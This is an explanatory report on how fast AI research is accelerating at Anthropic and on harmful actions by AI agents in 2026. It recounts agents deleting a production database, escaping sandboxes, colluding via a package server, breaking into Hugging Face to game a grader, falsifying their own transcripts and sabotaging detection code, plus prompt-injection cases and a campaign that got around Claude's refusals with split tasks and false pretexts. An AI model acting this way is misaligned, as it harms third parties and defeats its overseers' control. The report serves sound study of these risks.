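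Later figures range from 1.5 to 12, mostly because they measure different things. A system card is the document a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks.

| Date | Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Employees' estimates of their extra output with Claude Mythos Preview (median of 130) | 4 times |
| April to June 2026 | Code per developer, compared with the time before coding agents | 8 times |
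| August 2026 | Effect of AI on the pace of research, in the public risk report | Less than 2 times |
| September 2026 | Acceleration in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times |
| October 2026 | Employees' estimates of their productivity with the best internal model (average) | About 12 times |
| By early November 2026 | Acceleration in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 times |

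Anthropic concedes that the eightfold increase in code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, The Decoder reports. Thomas Kwa of METR, speaking only for himself, points out that code output can't rise very far if other research work is a strict bottleneck. If coding took up half of a researcher's time and each result needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding would only double the number of results, and with it the amount of code. An eightfold increase therefore means that researchers now generate a lot of code they wouldn't have bothered to write before, that agents also speed up the rest of the job, or both.

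The employees' estimates are harder to believe. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, on one straightforward reading, a fourfold gain would mean Anthropic would be equally happy without AI if its technical staff could do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Its author thought a gain that large was very unlikely. The 12-fold average reported by The Indian Express comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, and is double what staff reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

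According to the R&D Automation Index that Anthropic published in September, Claude led 26% of research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index may miss whatever those models fail to detect in their own work.

Claude leads 26% of the work. If it did that share instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). To double the pace, Claude would also have to speed up the work that people lead.

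### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

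The main publishable evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku system card because it includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Other choices of method gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, although 80,000 Hours reports that almost all were near 2.

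METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, to AI, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. On a simple reading, if progress is now twice as fast, Anthropic would be at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

Only part of the reasoning behind it is public. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of the argument, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but wouldn't explain why it has lasted. Researchers also told METR that AI had sped up their own areas, in one case because people could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked.

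The timing is also consistent with automated coding speeding up AI development, since progress accelerated around October 2025, when Claude had become able to write code by itself for hours. But METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, which makes the timing weaker evidence.

METR found that Claude, working entirely on its own, can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Most of the gain comes from people using Claude as an assistant, which agrees with the calculation from the automation index. Some researchers described "signs of life" that suggest fully autonomous contributions may come soon.

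METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to develop AI faster. That risk is real, but Anthropic is about to sell shares and also benefits from keeping its methods secret.

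Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists other limits on METR's independence. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities.

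Anthropic's August risk report shows why outside access is still valuable. In the public version, the company acknowledged that the speed-up from AI was large but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR used the private data to calculate a value of 1.97 for one leading indicator.

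Anthropic's public wording was technically accurate, but it hid how close the company was to its threshold for automated R&D. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic has since stated in its share filing that it has crossed the threshold. The company bases this on its current pace and on what it expects from its next models.

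### Spending, catching up and a single jump

According to Naam's summary of an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI. METR's finding about training compute addresses only part of this explanation, because a company can also spend more on experiments, staff and data.

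The two explanations also overlap. When Anthropic pays to run thousands of agents on research tasks, the cost counts as spending, but the agents do the work. To separate the two, we would need to know how much progress the same money would have bought without agents.

Anthropic may also have been catching up. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. As a hypothetical example, suppose Anthropic's index used to rise by 10 points a year while the index for the industry's best models rose by 13.5, and Anthropic's now rises by 19. Anthropic's index would be rising 1.9 times as fast as it used to, but only 1.4 times as fast as the industry's did.

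METR gives two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow, in which case 1.9 overstates the acceleration. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, in which case comparing them understates Anthropic's progress. 80,000 Hours reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced by it.

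The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, but by different reasoning. Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. In the example, if 5 of the 19 points came from such a jump, the lasting rate would be 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old rate.

The newer internal models show whether scores kept rising quickly after the jump. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos, but that the internal ones rule this out. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, adds that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence other than the test scores, but the scores were the only part Anthropic allowed it to publish. This may be true, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check it.

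AECI also consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other tasks. METR acknowledges this limitation but notes that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. In mathematics, for example, growth in test scores hasn't sped up much, although AI has started to solve famous open problems.

This objection weakens the feedback argument less than it weakens predictions about other jobs. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help the economy as a whole. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue, so AI research could accelerate while office work changes slowly. But research also includes choosing what to try, which is hard to check. OpenAI's agents also still fail at most of the company's four-to-eight-hour research tasks.

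### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

Even if METR is right about both the doubling and its cause, progress might stay at the new pace. Anthropic has also been adding staff and chips, and enough of both can speed up progress while ε stays below 1.

In a rough estimate published in September, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the acceleration of AI development sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual gain has been around 9% per point since coding agents came out. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold increase in productivity and 15% to a fourfold one. By their estimate, AI development could therefore speed up a lot without the acceleration sustaining itself.

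They find this only slightly reassuring because the gain per point has been rising recently, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The 9% also depends on engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them. If those estimates are too high, the true gain is even further below the threshold.

The 15% is uncertain too. It depends partly on the return to research, which Cunningham and colleagues calculate by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Two estimates that they cite for the whole training process put the growth in efficiency at 3.5 and 10 times a year. Suppose research effort grows 3.3-fold a year, about as fast as the total supply of AI chips:

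```
return with the lower estimate:   ln 3.5 / ln 3.3 = 1.05
return with the higher estimate:  ln 10  / ln 3.3 = 1.93
```

A higher return lowers the threshold proportionally, so the choice between these two estimates could matter more than the gap between 9% and 15%. The calculation is useful for organising the evidence, but it can't yet show whether AI companies are above or below the threshold.

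METR looked for shortages in algorithms, computing power or data that could stop the acceleration, and saw no evidence of significant ones over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view changed several times as new information came in, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. Cunningham and colleagues are somewhat more cautious about the longer term. Algorithms have historically improved while computing power kept growing, and a lack of electricity or capital could slow that growth.

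Cunningham works at METR, and his estimate came out before METR had finished its work at Anthropic, so this isn't a dispute between two camps.

### Data that would settle the question

AI companies already have, or could collect, the most useful numbers. Cunningham and colleagues ask for three kinds: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how companies divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found no public data on the cost of running agents. Without it, nobody can fully test Imas and Garicano's explanation against METR's.

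Anthropic has promised its own analysis of how fast it is progressing, but another overall multiplier alone will add little. The company could publish some of the redacted measurements after six months or a year, when they would be less useful to competitors. It could also let a second evaluator read METR's full report and publish a separate judgement of how much AI contributed. Naam goes further and wants companies to compete on transparency, as OpenAI has started to do by publishing monthly success rates.

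A company could measure the effect of AI more directly with an experiment. For a month, it could randomly assign some research teams to use last year's model and others the newest one, with both groups setting their goals in advance. This would be expensive, and it would show how much faster a team works but not how much faster the whole company does, since teams compete for computing power and a gain for one can delay another. Still, it would be much better evidence than employees' reports of how productive they feel.

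Scores from more models will also help. If Anthropic has simply doubled its pace, its index should keep rising along the new, steeper line. If the loop is strong enough to sustain itself, the line should keep getting steeper even without growth in staff and computing power. Anthropic is unlikely to stop adding either, so outsiders will need to know how fast both are growing to tell the two cases apart.

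## When agents take harmful actions nobody asked for

The agents that AI companies use for research run commands on the companies' own servers, often for hours and with nobody watching each step. If a chatbot recommends deleting the wrong folder, the user can notice the mistake before deleting anything, but an agent with a shell tool may delete the folder straight away, and the user finds out from the log.

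Long jobs also give an agent more chances to do damage. Suppose one tool call in 10,000 is seriously harmful. A session with 200 tool calls would then have about a 2% chance of containing one, and a company that runs 1,000 such sessions a week should expect about 20 harmful calls in that time. A wrong assumption can also affect the rest of a session, because it stays in the context and the agent bases later steps on it.

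An agent may also reach its goal in a way the user never thought to forbid. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular "updated" time. The site had no way to set that time. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had far more access than it needed, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time. This did no harm, but a user wouldn't expect an agent to take over the computer to set a timestamp.

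### A deleted production database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to PocketOS's cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Rental companies lost reservations and new sign-ups, and some couldn't find records for people arriving to pick up their cars.

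The article's title comes from the agent's explanation after it deleted the data. That explanation is poor evidence of why the agent did it, even though it reads like a confession, because a model can write a fluent explanation for almost anything in its context.

The deletion looks like a mistake that a human employee with the same access could have made. It did so much damage because one call could delete both the data and the backups. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blames an industry that connects agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards. The public account is largely his, and he had already contacted lawyers, so he had an interest in who got the blame.

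### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two reports from 26 August give most of the details. OpenAI wrote one and summarised it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR produced the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), with Redwood Research.

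The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, the agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to use it to retrieve a piece of data called a flag, which proves that the attack worked. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters its products use to block cyberattacks and gave some agents enough budget to run for days. Each agent had its own sandbox without direct internet access, but the sandboxes shared an internal server for installing software packages.

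Many of the tasks are impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be attacked through the stated weakness, and no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents, among other things. The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also available to customers.

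| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent that lacks a file leaves a note on the package server asking other agents for it. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package server. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices some of this activity. |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the package server. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents. The staff on call advise that the test doesn't need to stop. |
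| 4–7 July | Heavy traffic from the agents brings the server down. OpenAI rebuilds it, which wipes the agents' messages, and restarts its tests. |
| 8 July | Agents find a new way to leave messages and get back onto the internet. |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online and shares them. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face shuts them out on the 13th. |
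| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and a security alert starts an investigation. |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face and makes its involvement public. |

The agents were supposed to work alone. On 8 July, one that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help on the package server, and others found it and replied. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. By 13 July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched had used the server as a message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files.

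The agents divided up the work, set up mailboxes and let one another veto risky steps. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the group. But they sometimes impersonated one another by accident or overwrote one another's work.

### What the agents were after

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and received full marks. But some had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. The agents spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include, and according to OpenAI none of that work improved their scores.

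The agents tried to swap their assigned target programs for easier ones, alter the records of their own work, and tamper with the grader. These efforts led them to attack Hugging Face for private data, such as records of other ExploitGym runs, that might show how the grader worked.

About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% quickly joined. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data.

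METR had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hours. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the grader and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was understanding the grader for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI's summary puts more emphasis on the search for solutions, as did early press coverage. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

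METR says the two motives were often hard to tell apart, so the accounts differ less than they seem to. In both accounts, the agents attacked a real company to cheat on a test.

In the reasoning they write out before acting, many of the agents acknowledged that they had gone too far. One noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Another agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and a second agent vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person. Both accepted the veto, although the email would have gone out through a system that agents had already broken into.

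METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human. It found between three and six, and none of them did it.

At least 20% of the agents showed an interest in altering their own transcripts. About 7% falsified the record of some tool calls, though the cases METR found were only small, obvious tests. These efforts were aimed at the automatic grader, and METR found very little reasoning about deceiving people. It can't rule out more skilful tampering that it missed.

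METR's team had only six days at OpenAI, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. METR worries that Sol's summaries were too charitable and can't rule out that some were deliberately misleading. OpenAI also limited the inquiry's scope. Fortune (2026) noted in August that the inquiry concentrated on the week of the attack, which left out how the behaviour arose in training.

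### Discovery and response

OpenAI was slow to realise that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI staff investigating the break-in to the company's research cluster found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack.

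Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One team had seen the message board in May, but the leaders who dealt with the server outage in July didn't know about it. The leaders fixed the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing.

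After the discovery, OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests and shut down and locked away the research model. It says the incident didn't affect its customers' data. When a model at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above uses tools in training or testing, OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring of the model's written reasoning. If the monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also paused some training, which the next section covers.

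### Other cases in 2026

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, some of them as early as April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 had put a malicious package on PyPI, a public site for sharing Python code, and the package ran on 15 systems. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer.

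The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has published one of the few counts that include runs where nothing went wrong. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs. About 8% of runs were therefore affected, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 15%.

The 19 actions occurred in fewer runs than the 18 or so they would probably have been spread over if they had been independent accidents, so an agent that oversteps once seems more likely to do so again in the same run. Either some tasks make overstepping more likely, or an agent that has crossed one boundary becomes more willing to cross another. The Hugging Face transcripts contain examples of both.

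### Whether training teaches agents to overstep

One explanation is that agents learn to overstep because training rewards them for passing checks. OpenAI partly accepts this. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the company concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment (getting models to behave as intended) as of security.

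The incentive to cheat is easy to see when a task is impossible. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, an agent that stops and reports the problem gets the same reward as one that fails, so even a cheat that works only 5% of the time has a higher expected reward than stopping. If correctly reporting an impossible task earned 0.5, cheating would have to work more than half the time to have a higher expected reward. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that reward agents for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

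OpenAI also found direct examples of training rewarding this behaviour. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. In a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

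The model also trained during the weeks when the first message board and the internet access were available, so it may have practised much of what its agents did in July. But a model may also probe more as it becomes more capable, just because it can, so the rising rates don't prove that the rewards caused the behaviour. OpenAI says only that reinforcement "may have contributed". METR has called for outside investigators to check whether misbehaviour like this can be traced to particular training runs. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months.

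*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, came closer to isolating the cause. Researchers gave a model that had only learned to predict text descriptions of ways to cheat on coding tasks. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones they knew it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, and around the same time it began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

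Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but the model still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting worked better. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared. What a model learns from cheating therefore seems to depend partly on whether it has learned that cheating is wrong.

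This is good evidence that reward hacking can lead to worse behaviour, but the researchers taught the model the tricks and chose tasks where the tricks would work. The agents in the Hugging Face attack also behaved differently from Anthropic's model. They were still trying to beat a grader, and METR saw little sign that they wanted to deceive people or do damage for its own sake. Their behaviour looks more like ordinary reward hacking by unusually skilled agents that had a lot of time and other agents to work with. That is somewhat reassuring about their aims, but the harm to Hugging Face was much the same.

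Training for cooperation and persistence probably also contributed. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of teaching agents to work together, which is useful when they share a task. The PocketOS deletion is harder to explain through rewards, since the agent could not have passed any check by deleting a customer's data.

### Whether faulty set-ups are to blame

Crane blamed the PocketOS deletion on a faulty set-up, which also explains part of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, let their sandboxes share a server and didn't monitor their reasoning during the test. It later measured how often a model tried to break into other systems while working on ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's products.

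That is a very large effect without any change to the model, and it is the best evidence that the set-up was to blame. But OpenAI calls some of these experiments preliminary, and nobody outside the company has repeated them. A hundredfold drop would still leave about seven attackers out of 700. They would have had much less help from one another, but it took only one agent to find the credentials that let the others in.

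OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the investigation, so this test was easier than detecting something new.

Weak isolation let the agents get out, but it doesn't explain why they tried. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents escaped by combining previously unknown weaknesses. Their instructions limited them to the stated weakness, and many of them understood that Hugging Face was off limits. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face without changing what the agents were willing to do.

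The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Dario Amodei, hype, AI safety, and the explosion of vibe-coded AI disasters*, calls it "half right" to blame users when a coding agent destroys their data. An experienced programmer would have kept separate backups, but AI companies now sell these tools to people without that experience, and the agents don't always take such precautions themselves. He concludes that companies still need software engineers to supervise the agents. His argument is convincing for PocketOS, because a backup out of the agent's reach would have made the deletion a minor problem, whatever the reason for it.

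### How rare such cases are

Narayanan and Kapoor think stories of deleted databases spread because such carelessness is unusual, but they wrote *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* before the Hugging Face attack became public.

OpenAI's description of the attack gives them some support. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that needed impossible tasks, very persistent agents and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. Few companies run tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks with the filters off. Even among those agents, only a small minority found the message board.

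Carelessness at a small company can't explain all the cases. OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the most experienced people in the field, and both took months to discover or disclose what their agents had done. If the developers of the models weren't careful enough to avoid such incidents, many of their customers won't be either.

The published cases are also weak evidence of how often agents take harmful actions. PocketOS's founder posted about the deletion, but another company might restore its data and keep quiet. OpenAI might have taken longer to notice its agents' part in the attack if the agents hadn't also broken into OpenAI's own systems. A harmful action that is rare in any one session can still happen often across all users, as with the invented figure of one tool call in 10,000.

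OpenAI could help settle this by publishing data from Codex, which has an automatic reviewer that checks tool calls needing extra permission. The data could show how often the reviewer blocks an action outside the user's request, and how often users later report one it missed. This would begin to provide the better data that Narayanan and Kapoor want.

### Tests with the safeguards off

Most of the serious cases happened in security tests, where the developer had asked the model to attack something and removed the usual protections. The Institute's 8% therefore doesn't measure the chance that a coding agent will overstep while fixing an online shop. An attempted attack in such a test also isn't necessarily a sign of bad aims, because the model had been asked to attack software.

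But the missing safeguards don't excuse breaking into a real company. AI companies have to test models without safeguards to learn what they can do, so isolation has to work without them too. An agent that ignores a clear limit in a test may also do so elsewhere if its safeguards fail or a user removes them.

The behaviour began in tasks that didn't involve hacking. On 8 May, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents it couldn't open. After a long search for another way, it tried to break through the package server to reach the internet. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database it couldn't reach, and left the first note asking others for help.

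## Attacks on agents, insecure code and human supervision

Nobody told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. People can also deliberately make agents do harm, either by hiding instructions in something an agent will read or by using their own agents to commit crimes.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives the system prompt, the user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of text. Training teaches the model to give some of this text more authority than the rest, but the model can get it wrong. Database programmers solved a similar problem by sending commands and customers' data separately, so that a customer can't run a command by typing it into a name field. Nobody has built an equally strict separation into a language model.

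In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in an email, a web page or a bug report, and the agent treats it as an instruction. The danger is greatest when an agent reads text from strangers, holds private data and can send messages out, a combination that the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An agent that can't send anything out can't leak a shop's customer list, though it might still delete the list. Coding agents often meet all three conditions, because they read other people's code, can see a company's passwords and can use the internet.

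In February 2026, this kind of weakness led to an attack on users of Cline, an open-source coding agent. Cline's developers used a separate agent to sort bug reports, which anyone could submit. In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan explains how text planted in a bug report could take over the sorting agent and eventually expose the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. Soon after he made this public, someone used stolen credentials to publish a version that also installed OpenClaw, another agent, on users' computers. Users downloaded that version about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it. OpenClaw isn't malware, but the attacker could have installed something much worse. An agent that only sorts bug reports shouldn't have been able to expose those credentials.

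Most public examples of attacks on AI agents are still demonstrations by researchers. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to attack agents.

Attackers can also hide instructions in the extensions that people add to their agents. Ox Security, which sells security products, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. Of the agent skills it flagged as suspicious, 26% contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions, and 44% contained instructions for agents to send data out. None ran malicious code on installation, which is what many older security checks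 are designed to detect. The percentages cover only flagged skills, so they don't show how common dangerous skills are overall.

### Success rates of attacks and defences

The success rate depends heavily on where the agent works and how often the attacker can try. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and, in a later article, for Opus 4.8. The browser result for Opus 5 comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The last two rows come from a test by the security firm Gray Swan, reported in Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

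| Model | Setting | Attacker's tries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser, no safeguards | 1 | 31.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser, with safeguards | 1 | 0.5% |
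| Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan test | 15 | 20.0% |

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one setting and failed most of the time in another, so a single figure for a model's resistance means little. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on about 0.05% of attacks that arrived directly in a chat but did worse against those that came through tools and outside content.

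Repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed. In the Gray Swan test, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of fifteen attempts succeeded 20% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be about 38%. It is lower probably because some scenarios resist attack however often the attacker tries, while others fail within a few attempts.

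The result for Opus 5 in the browser is excellent, but 129 scenarios can't establish that the true attack success rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample, a rate as high as 2.3% would still be consistent with no successes. Other samples may be much smaller. The 78.6% and 57.1% for Opus 4.6 would fit 11 and 8 successes in 14 scenarios, which would mean the safeguards reduced the number of successes by only three.

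Real attackers also change their methods when one fails. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports a study of defences for small models in which fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, while persistent attackers succeeded on up to 10% of 40 hard tasks. Training on more attacks could even leave an agent easier to hijack, because a large collection may repeat the same attack many times.

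Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people made 6,000 failed attempts to get a secret out of an agent running on Opus 4.6. He thinks the companies' training is making these attacks much harder, but still advises against using an agent where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage. Even if every attempt was equally good, 6,000 failures would be consistent with a success rate of up to about one in 2,000, and a criminal can send 2,000 emails cheaply. Schneier likewise says preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

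### An espionage campaign run with an agent

Resistance to prompt injection doesn't help when the attacker is the person running the agent. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group that the company believes worked for the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

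Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with human operators making perhaps four to six important decisions per target. The operators chose the targets and approved each move to the next stage. To get around Claude's training to refuse such work, they split the operation into tasks that looked harmless on their own and falsely told Claude they were testing security for a legitimate company.

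Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as secret. The attackers therefore had to check its results, as software developers do.

Some security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing too little technical evidence for others to check its claims. The 80–90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and it doesn't measure how much more the group achieved than it would have with ordinary hacking tools. Still, a small team that only has to make a few decisions per target can attack more organisations at once, even if the agent does nothing an expert couldn't do.

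Newer models may refuse more of this work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests to agents, such as requests to help with fraud, more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the group's individual requests looked innocent. Anthropic could detect the campaign because Claude runs on Anthropic's servers, where the company could see many requests together. Nobody can monitor requests this way when attackers run a downloaded model on their own machines.

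### Vulnerabilities in agent-written code

An agent can also create an opening for attackers while doing ordinary work. The shop's coding agent might add a page where customers can look up their orders, but the page doesn't check that each order belongs to the customer requesting it. The page works and the tests pass, but anyone can read other people's orders.

People make this mistake too, so a study has to compare agents with people to show whether agents are worse. *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025) compared a language model's fixes with the developers' own for more than 20,000 problems in open-source projects. The model introduced nearly nine times as many new vulnerabilities as the developers did. But the model was Llama 3.3, which is older and worked without an agent's tools. The researchers also tried three agents on some of the problems and found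 many vulnerabilities in their fixes too, particularly when the agents had more freedom.

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 200 harder tasks, all features that human programmers had originally built with a security flaw. In the best-known result, SWE-agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 produced a working solution for 61% of the tasks but a secure one for only 10.5%, so more than four in five working solutions were insecure. Since people had got every one of these features wrong the first time, the study can't show that agents are less careful than people, but it does show that we can infer little about a program's security from the fact that it works.

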